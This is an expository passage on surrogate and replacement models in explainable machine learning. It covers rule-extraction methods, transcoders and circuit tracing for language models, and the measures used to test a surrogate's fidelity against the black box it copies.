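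Joining makes rules more general. In Setzu and colleagues' example, one rule denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies them to anyone aged 40 or over. The joined rule denies loans to anyone aged 40 or over, with no condition on the job because only one of the original rules had it.

Cutting leaves the rule with higher fidelity unchanged and restricts the other one, but it can remove more than the overlap. Suppose the higher-fidelity rule denies loans of at least €10,000 to people aged 25 or over, and the other accepts loans above €8,000 for people aged 20 or over. They conflict only for people of at least 25 who want at least €10,000. GLocalX subtracts the ranges one feature at a time, so the second rule shrinks to people aged 20 to 25 who want €8,000 to €10,000. It no longer covers a 22-year-old who wants €12,000 or a 40-year-old who wants €9,000, although the two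 rules did not conflict for either of them. If no other rule covers them, they get the default prediction, which is the majority class. When several rules apply to the same person, GLocalX uses the most accurate one.

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on three public datasets and on confidential Italian tax-fraud data. Their detailed example is a random forest trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to 6, which can run without the forest and agreed with it on 86% of test cases. But the forest predicted reoffending correctly for only 54.8% of test cases, so the rules are a fairly good copy of a poor model. An ordinary decision tree trained on the true labels was more accurate, at 58.7%, though it was far too large to read.

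The six rules are also less clear than one would expect from such a short list. One predicts that anyone who has spent less than 8 units of time in prison will reoffend. Two others make the same prediction for subsets of these people, and another pair of rules overlaps in the same way. The printed outcomes may be swapped, because the rules predict that men under 45 with four or more prior offenses will not reoffend, while the group predicted to reoffend averages 9.9 prior offenses. No rule uses race, but 70% of the people covered by the rules that predict reoffending were African American, compared with 50% for the other rules. An auditor would therefore have to apply the rules to real cases to notice a possible bias.

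Fidelity tended to be highest when Setzu and colleagues kept about the best 5% of the merged rules, and lower when they kept about 25%. They suspect that some poor rules were kept because they happened to do well on one batch.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds global rules directly from attributions. For each case, it marks every feature that accounts for more than 1% of the total absolute attribution. It then looks for sets of features that are marked together in at least 1% of the cases with the same predicted class. To limit the number of sets, it keeps a set only if adding any other feature would make it match fewer cases. For example, if power is marked in every case where age and distance both are, CFIRE keeps the set of all three and ignores the pair.

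For each set of features, CFIRE draws the smallest box, such as "age 18 to 25 and power 90 to 150", that contains the corresponding cases. If the box also contains too many cases from other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. CFIRE then repeatedly picks the box that covers the most cases not yet covered, until it has a short list. It can use attributions from SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients (a method for neural networks), and keeps the version that agrees best with the black box.

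Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, with 50 similarly accurate neural networks for each. They compared it with Anchors, which searches for a high-precision rule around each case and then selects some of these rules to explain the whole model. When both methods had the same number of rules, CFIRE did better on average on 13 of the 14 datasets, though the results overlapped on 5 of them. Without a limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better on 8 datasets but used up to three times as many rules as CFIRE.

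CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the cases used to build them. In one example, about whether people donated blood in a certain period, CFIRE needed two rules:

- No donation: a past total between 250 and 4,250.
- Donation: a past total between 1,250 and 8,500, and a last donation 1 to 4 months ago.

Someone with a total of 9,000 matches neither rule. Müller and colleagues regard such limits as a strength, because the data provide no evidence about more extreme cases. An insurer that must quote every applicant a price would need another rule for people who match none.

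## Replacement models for language models

The methods described so far work with input features that people can name, such as age or engine power. A language model's inputs are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and knowing which tokens mattered explains little about how the model reached its prediction. Researchers therefore look for readable units inside the model. They train sparse components to imitate parts of the network, then substitute them for those parts to create a *replacement model*.

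### Layers, activations and transcoders

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. In most layers, an attention block copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's list separately. Each block adds its output to the list. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input are its *activations*. The units inside an MLP are called neurons, and many are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated concepts.

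A *transcoder* is a wide substitute for one MLP. It receives the same input $x$ and learns to produce the same output, but it does so through *sparse features*, internal units of which only a few are active at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when each feature is active, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what the feature adds to the output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the basic loss as

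$$\lVert \hat y - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

This objective has the same form as an ordinary surrogate's, with the MLP's output as the target instead of the whole model's prediction. But the penalty depends on how much of the transcoder is active for one input, not on its size, so a transcoder can have a million features as long as few are active at once.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared them with sparse autoencoders, which are similar but reproduce a layer's activations instead of its computation. The transcoders did at least as well on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its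 output. Transcoders with this path had a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions than sparse autoencoders did.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to explain single predictions. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and apply the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It has five steps:

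1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. **Swap it in.** The transcoder's outputs take the place of all the MLP outputs. The attention blocks stay.
3. **Adjust the replacement for one prompt.** Run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention block looked, and keep those attention patterns fixed. Then add an *error term* at every layer and token to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's.
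4. **Draw a graph.** Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Its edges show how much each node directly contributes to another.
5. **Prune the graph**, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the prediction.

In the first step, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

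$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The training loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty,

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one long vector and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

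Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations at each layer. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which makes the graph easy to calculate. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature, the edge between them has a value of 1.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows parallel paths. One path adds the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the full sum. Together, the paths favor 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to other behaviors of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

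### More readable, but not smaller

A replacement model is easier to read than the original language model but not smaller, whereas a price table with 96 rows is both easier to read and much smaller than 793 trees. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, on 1 billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this transcoder would have about 63 billion parameters. That is more than 20 times as many as the Gemma model has, and the replacement model also needs the original's attention blocks.

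The replacement model is easier to read because few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, but an average of only 88 are active per token. The graph for even a short prompt can still have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The table shows how far Ameisen and colleagues could prune the graph for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score, explained below, measures how much of the computation the remaining nodes account for.

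| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

People also have to label the features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### The replacement model running alone

Before it is adjusted for a particular prompt, the replacement model can run on any text, so its fidelity can be measured like that of any other surrogate. With the largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's in 50% of cases. This is far better than chance, since the model chooses from a large vocabulary, but far too low for the replacement to be used in place of the original.

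The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding easy tokens probably lowers the match, while excluding the model's mistakes probably raises it, so the match on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own memory tasks. The two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts, so the gap does not show that replacement models improved that much in a year.

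Small errors in each layer can add up to a wrong prediction. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7%. An error in one layer also changes the input to the next. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, so when the replacement runs alone, it receives inputs unlike those in its training data.

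### The per-prompt model and its error terms

After the adjustments for one prompt, the replacement model matches the original's activations and predictions exactly. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If one number in an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.4, the error term adds the missing 0.6. A useless transcoder that always gave zero would also match exactly, with an error term of 5.0.

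Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the prediction depends on error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error term. *Completeness* gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

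In an invented example, the predicted token gets 70% of its input from a feature and 30% from an error term. That feature gets 80% of its input from a token in the prompt and 20% from another error term. The replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, while completeness lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Adding another feature to the path, also with 20% of its input from errors, would lower the replacement score to 0.45 but hardly change completeness.

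This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders, which have shorter paths, score higher than per-layer ones, in which each feature contributes to only one MLP output. In a graph about an analogy between capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In another graph, about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, while completeness was nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78).

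Others have since built and improved such transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models. Its transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance, leaving the rest to error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a fixed total of active features among the layers instead of giving each layer the same number. With 360 active features per token, this slightly raised the replacement score (by 0.04) and completeness (by 0.008) on 100 prompts.

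Averages can hide prompts on which the graph explains almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph with few error terms can also leave out the important step, because it takes the attention patterns as given. For example, when a prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a prediction may depend on one feature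 having switched another off. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps a model took.

### Checking the graph by changing the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test whether it also describes the original model. They change a feature's contribution inside the original model and check whether later features and the prediction change as the graph implies.

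In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6 in 36, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the estimate of the sum's size was still in the nineties and 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the sign of the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

They also tested the graphs more systematically, by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs, where 1 would mean that both rank in the same order. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features influence each other.

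The tests are less demanding than they look, for three reasons that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge:

- They keep attention patterns fixed during the tests, so a direct edge in the graph is almost certain to pass. The real test is whether the effects further along the path appear.
- They usually tried the change over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.
- They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation to change the prediction, because setting it to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

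A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and in the per-prompt replacement. The two match exactly before the change, so any difference afterwards comes from how they respond to it. One layer later, the changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects over the next few layers than for its effects near the end of the network.

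Larger transcoders had higher fidelity, matching the original model's top prediction more often, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful. The transcoder that best matches the original's predictions therefore may not give the most trustworthy graph.

### The same output from a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model does not use. The original model here computes the absolute value of each input separately. A faithful transcoder needs two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah then repeats one data point many times in the training data. Its first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder learns a feature specifically for this point, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

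For example, a feature could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and add the result to all three outputs. At the repeated point, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the correct outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but this feature gives 0.9 for all three. It combines inputs that the original treats separately, and measuring the reconstruction error at the repeated point does not detect this.

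Olah suggests comparing *Jacobians*, tables that show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A small change in $x_1$ affects only the first output of the original, but all three outputs of the transcoder with the special feature. Penalizing the difference between the Jacobians in the training loss removed the special feature in the toy example, although some other features were still slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons jointly represent many concepts. He sees some reason for optimism because a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can differ.

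Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. This lets them produce correct outputs while skipping steps that the model takes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model of Boolean logic whose mechanism is known. Suppose the model's first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder's first-layer features can instead detect the input combinations for which both are true and write the final answer directly to the second layer's output, so the graph shows one step instead of two.

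The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* encourages such shortcuts. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, its joined decoder vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If two separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their decoder lengths add up to 2. At equal activations, the single feature therefore receives a smaller penalty, and the tanh function can widen the gap.

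The same incentive also makes the graphs simpler. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. This is helpful if the later layers only amplify the same information. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model also has this mutual reinforcement, their transcoder is unfaithful in this case.

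Whether a skipped step matters depends on what the replacement model is used for. The shortcut predicts the toy model's answer equally well, but it is misleading for predicting what happens when someone disables the second layer's check. Real language models have no known mechanism to compare with, so the evidence for skipped steps in them is only indirect.

### Are the features already there as neurons?

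Transcoders are worth training only if they find structure that the original neurons do not already show. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with a simple alternative that keeps only the most active neurons, and both kinds did much better on all their measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, argues that suitable attribution methods can find small circuits among the neurons themselves.

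In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features closely matched a single neuron in both what activated them and what they added to the output. In late layers, these "neuron features" made up about half of all active features. On average, they fired more than ten times as often as other features.

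Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested stability by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A feature counts as repeated if the second transcoder contains a close match.

| Features in the transcoder | Repeated features | Repeated features that match a neuron | Share of activations from repeated features |
|---|---|---|---|
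| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The largest transcoder had about 30 times as many features as the smallest, but only about twice as many features that reappeared when it was trained with another seed. These made up only about 2% of its features. Two researchers who trained the same transcoder with different seeds could therefore draw graphs with mostly different features for the same prediction, although some of those features might have similar meanings.

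The neuron features also accounted for nearly all the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's. The similarity was about 0.3 with all features, about the same with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with only the others. This suggests that the other features help reconstruct the MLP's output but don't reflect how it responds to small changes in its input.

Neurons can also make a good replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's predicted probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the linear map, neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues also found. The improvement may come partly from the training target, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained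 the map directly to keep the predictions close, while transcoders normally learn only to reproduce MLP outputs.

Transcoders still did better at detecting narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that fire on particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in its strongest example, while neurons almost never did. Some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than the neurons when the number of active features was close to the usual number. Ameisen and colleagues had already written that per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons can give useful graphs, and that better methods than theirs will probably appear.

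These results apply mainly to per-layer transcoders. For cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence from two small models, in which the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least. They recommend that researchers compare any transcoder with a baseline of sparse neurons and look most closely at features that reappear when the transcoder is retrained with another seed and that match the original MLP's computation.

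## Testing whether the simple model is faithful

Karim and colleagues' decision tree agreed with a neural network on 91% of gene-expression cases. The GLM from maidrr had an $R^2$ of 0.94 on the Belgian motor portfolio, bemtpl, and a replacement model matched a language model's top token half the time. These results aren't comparable because each uses a different measure and kind of input. To make a fidelity figure informative, the analyst has to specify the inputs, hold some of them out, choose measures that suit the decision, and compare the result with simple baselines. The analyst also has to look for groups on which the two models disagree, and check whether the models use the same features when their predictions match.

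### Fixing the inputs and holding some out

The test inputs should resemble the cases the simple model will be used on, and neither model should have been trained or tuned on them. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each dataset, using 50% to train the black box, 30% to fit the simple model, 10% to tune it, and 10% to test both models.

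An insurer with 100,000 policies would have 10,000 for the test under this split. Measuring fidelity requires only the black box's predictions, not recorded claims, so the insurer could also include people who asked for a quote but never bought a policy. More rows make the result more precise. An agreement of 97% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points on 200 rows and 0.2 points on 10,000.

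The analyst should also measure fidelity on the rows used for fitting, since comparing it with fidelity on the test rows helps to find the cause of a poor copy. If fidelity is high on the fitting rows and low on the test rows, the surrogate probably needs more queries or more representative ones. If it is low on both, the surrogate is too simple or the fitting procedure failed. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports such a fitting failure in neural networks trained to imitate other networks. Many of the copies fell far short of full agreement even when both networks had the same architecture, which made a perfect copy possible. The paper identifies the difficulty of the optimization as a key reason.

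### What each measure misses

Write $f_i$ and $g_i$ for the predictions of the black box and the simple model on test case $i$, and $\bar f$ for the black box's average prediction. For numerical predictions, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g_i - f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a model that always predicts $\bar f$, and negative for anything worse. For classes, the usual measure is label agreement,

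$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_i = f_i],$$

the share of cases that both models put in the same class. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the models put the cases in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$ and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation does not measure the size of the predictions. A GLM that predicted twice the black box's claim rate for every customer would have a perfect rank correlation with the black box, but it would double every customer's price.

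Label agreement ignores how confident the models are. Suppose the black box gives a loan applicant a 51% probability of approval. A surrogate that gives 99% assigns the same label, while one that gives 49% does not. Stanton and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full predicted probabilities and is zero when they are identical. For this applicant, the divergence is 1.57 with the 99% surrogate and 0.0008 with the 49% surrogate.

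$R^2$ is based on squared absolute errors, so it can be high despite large percentage errors in small predictions. It also averages over all cases, so large errors on rare cases may hardly lower it. Both effects matter for maidrr's GLM. Henckaerts and colleagues invented three customers for the bemtpl portfolio and compared the GLM's predicted claims per year with the black box's.

| Customer | Black box | GLM | GLM relative to black box |
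|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.2847 | 0.3861 | 36% higher |
| Medium risk | 0.1398 | 0.1231 | 12% lower |
| Low risk | 0.0502 | 0.0413 | 18% lower |

If the expected cost of a claim is the same under both models, the high-risk customer's technical price is also 36% higher with the GLM. This customer's error lowers $R^2$ about 130 times as much as the low-risk customer's, although an 18% change in price matters to the low-risk customer too.

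Calculating several measures for just these three customers shows how much the choice matters. The rank correlation is 1, because both models put the customers in the same order. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.99, and $R^2$ is only 0.62. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) proposes a measure based on relative errors,

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|f_i - g_i|}{\max(|f_i|, |g_i|)},$$

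which gives 0.81.

We cannot estimate from three invented customers how often such gaps occur in the portfolio, but the overall $R^2$ of 0.94 suggests that gaps as large as the high-risk customer's are rare. That customer is a young driver in Brussels with a poor claims record and a new, powerful diesel car. Because the GLM multiplies the effects of these features, small differences from the black box can compound. Five effects that are each 6.3% higher than the black box's would produce the 36% gap. The GLM's prediction may even be closer to the truth, but we cannot check this because invented customers have no actual claims.

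### When one class is rare

Suppose a bank's black box approves 30 of 1,000 loan applicants. A model that declines everyone agrees with the black box 97% of the time but identifies none of the approved applicants. The table compares this model with a surrogate that also approves 30 applicants, 18 of whom the black box approved.

| Measure | Declines everyone | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 97.0% | 97.6% |
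| Agreement on applicants the black box approves | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement on applicants the black box declines | 100% | 98.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Overall agreement differs by only 0.6 points, so an analyst should report agreement separately for each class the black box predicts. Cohen's kappa combines the classes in one number, $(A - A_e)/(1 - A_e)$, where $A$ is the overall agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its own approval rate but chose applicants independently of the other.

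Balagopalan and colleagues came across an extreme version of this problem when they studied whether surrogates are equally faithful for different demographic groups. In one test, they predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam using only features that carried no information about race. Every model then predicted the same class for every student, so fidelity was equal across groups but the explanations were trivial.

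In a similar test on intensive-care patients, the black box predicted death for only about 3% of them. The surrogates matched its predicted labels about equally often for men and women. But when Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by AUC, treating the black box's predicted classes as the true ones, the tree surrogates had gaps of up to 6.6 points. With so few positive predictions, a handful of patients can noticeably change the AUC, so these gaps are also uncertain.

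### Baselines

The simplest baseline is a model that always gives the most common answer. A stricter baseline is a model of the same type and size as the surrogate, fitted to the recorded outcomes. If it agrees with the black box as well as the surrogate does, fitting to the black box's predictions has added no fidelity. This can happen in practice, since maidrr's GLM was fitted to claims but still had a higher $R^2$ than the tree surrogate on all six portfolios.

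Two accurate models will agree on many cases even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, because they can both be right on at most 55% and both wrong on at most 5%. The middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle classifier agrees with the strongest more often than the weakest does because it is more accurate, not because it learned from the strongest.

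Their solution is a control. For an insurer, it would work as follows:

1. Train another black box independently, for instance with a different seed or sample.
2. Fit a control surrogate to it, using the same procedure as for the original surrogate.
3. Measure how well each surrogate agrees with the original black box.

If the original surrogate reaches 92% and the control 91%, nearly all the agreement comes from patterns that any good model of these data would learn. The surrogate may still be useful for describing those patterns, but it reveals little about what is peculiar to this black box, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

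### Where disagreement gathers

A surrogate that disagrees with the black box on 5% of all cases is more worrying if most of those cases come from one group of people. Balagopalan and colleagues compared fidelity across groups on four datasets, using two kinds of global surrogate, a GAM and a small decision tree. The table shows how far fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the average, in percentage points of label agreement, when the black box was a neural network.

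| Prediction | Groups | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of these gaps are small. The large ones come from the only dataset with five groups. Some of those groups may have few students in a test set of about 2,000, so the worst group is likely to look worse partly by chance. But the gaps were consistent over five repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 2.7 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and giving every group equal weight when fitting the trees did not reliably reduce the gaps.

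Differences between groups matter especially when someone uses the surrogate to judge whether the black box is fair. Suppose the black box approves 40% of men and 30% of women, while the surrogate approves 38% of men and 36% of women. The gap in approval rates is 10 points for the black box but 2 for the surrogate, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would underestimate the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in the gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the surrogate's prediction minus the black box's. In the example, the average errors are −2 points for men and +6 for women, and the difference of −8 is the change in the gap from 10 to 2. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel, so a surrogate can reproduce the gap and still be wrong about many individuals. An auditor therefore needs both the average error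 and the label agreement for each group.

Fidelity is also worth checking in groups that aren't demographic. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* measures fidelity separately for each rule, because each rule describes only a subset of the cases. An insurer could also fit a small tree to the difference between the two models' predictions, to find combinations of features where the models disagree that nobody had thought to check.

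### High fidelity does not mean high accuracy

A surrogate's error on the true outcome $y$ has two parts:

$$y - g = (y - f) + (f - g).$$

Fidelity measures only $f - g$. Eshbaugh uses a *linearity score* $\lambda(f)$, the $R^2$ of the best linear surrogate for a neural network $f$, to study what fidelity leaves out.

Eshbaugh compared each network with its linear surrogate and, on two of the three datasets, with an ordinary linear model trained directly on the outcomes. One dataset was artificial, with $y = x \sin x$ plus noise, and another contained medical insurance costs. The last three columns show each model's $R^2$ against the true outcomes.

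| Data | Linearity score | Network | Linear surrogate | Linear model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \sin x$ | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The artificial data test whether the score is low when it should be. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but predicted actual costs worse than the linear model trained on those costs.

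The abstract mentions "several cases" in which a high-fidelity surrogate did worse than a linear baseline, but the reported results include only one, the medical insurance data. The gap there is also surprisingly large. If both linear models were least-squares fits on the rows used for scoring, the difference of 0.11 in $R^2$ would be linear structure that the network had missed. Adding that structure to the network's predictions would raise their $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems too high for medical costs. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of rows or from how the models were trained.

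The third dataset contains California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income, then also tested them on the lowest and highest 10%. Eshbaugh's 2026 workshop poster gives the full results. Errors are root mean squared, so lower is better.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
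| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in the middle and at the top, but its fidelity did not predict which model was more accurate. The surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top, where the network's error was large.

Distillation experiments also show that fidelity and accuracy do not always rise together. Stanton and colleagues trained one image classifier to imitate another of the same size, and adding artificial images to the training data raised the copy's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. A copy can be more accurate than the original only by disagreeing with it, so a closer copy may lose that advantage. When the original was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. For language models, *On the Generalization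 vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the original and task performance.

Fidelity is still useful for describing a black box. A linearity score of 0.92 is good evidence that a linear formula captures most of the variation in the network's predictions on those inputs. A low linearity score does not rule out other simple surrogates, since a tree with enough leaves could follow $x \sin x$ closely. Surrogates are not always less accurate than models trained on outcomes, as TREPAN's trees showed, so an analyst has to measure accuracy separately from fidelity.

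### Comparing the reasons

In the earlier example of young drivers with powerful cars, the two models agreed on almost every policy but used different features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that this is common with correlated features, and that a feature such as race may be important to the explanation model but not to the black box.

To put numbers on the example, let $a$ be +1 for young drivers and −1 for older ones, and let $p$ be +1 for powerful cars and −1 for others. Half the drivers are young, half the cars are powerful, and $a$ equals $p$ for 98% of policies. The black box uses only age and the surrogate only power:

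$$f = 10 + 4a, \qquad g = 10 + 4p.$$

The surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.92, and its predictions are identical to the black box's for 98% of policies. But for a sixty-year-old with a powerful car, the black box predicts 6 claims per 100 policies and the surrogate predicts 14.

Comparing attributions, a test of *internal fidelity*, reveals the difference even on cases where the predictions match. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Both averages are zero here. For a young driver with a powerful car, both models predict 14, but SHAP attributes all 4 extra claims to age in the black box and to power in the surrogate.

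*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes two ways to turn such comparisons into a score. The first counts how many of the $k$ most important features the two models share, averaged over many cases. With $k = 1$, the overlap in this example is zero. The second compares counterfactuals, which are changes to a case that would alter the prediction. The black box's prediction for this driver falls below 10 only if the age changes, while the surrogate's does so only if the car changes.

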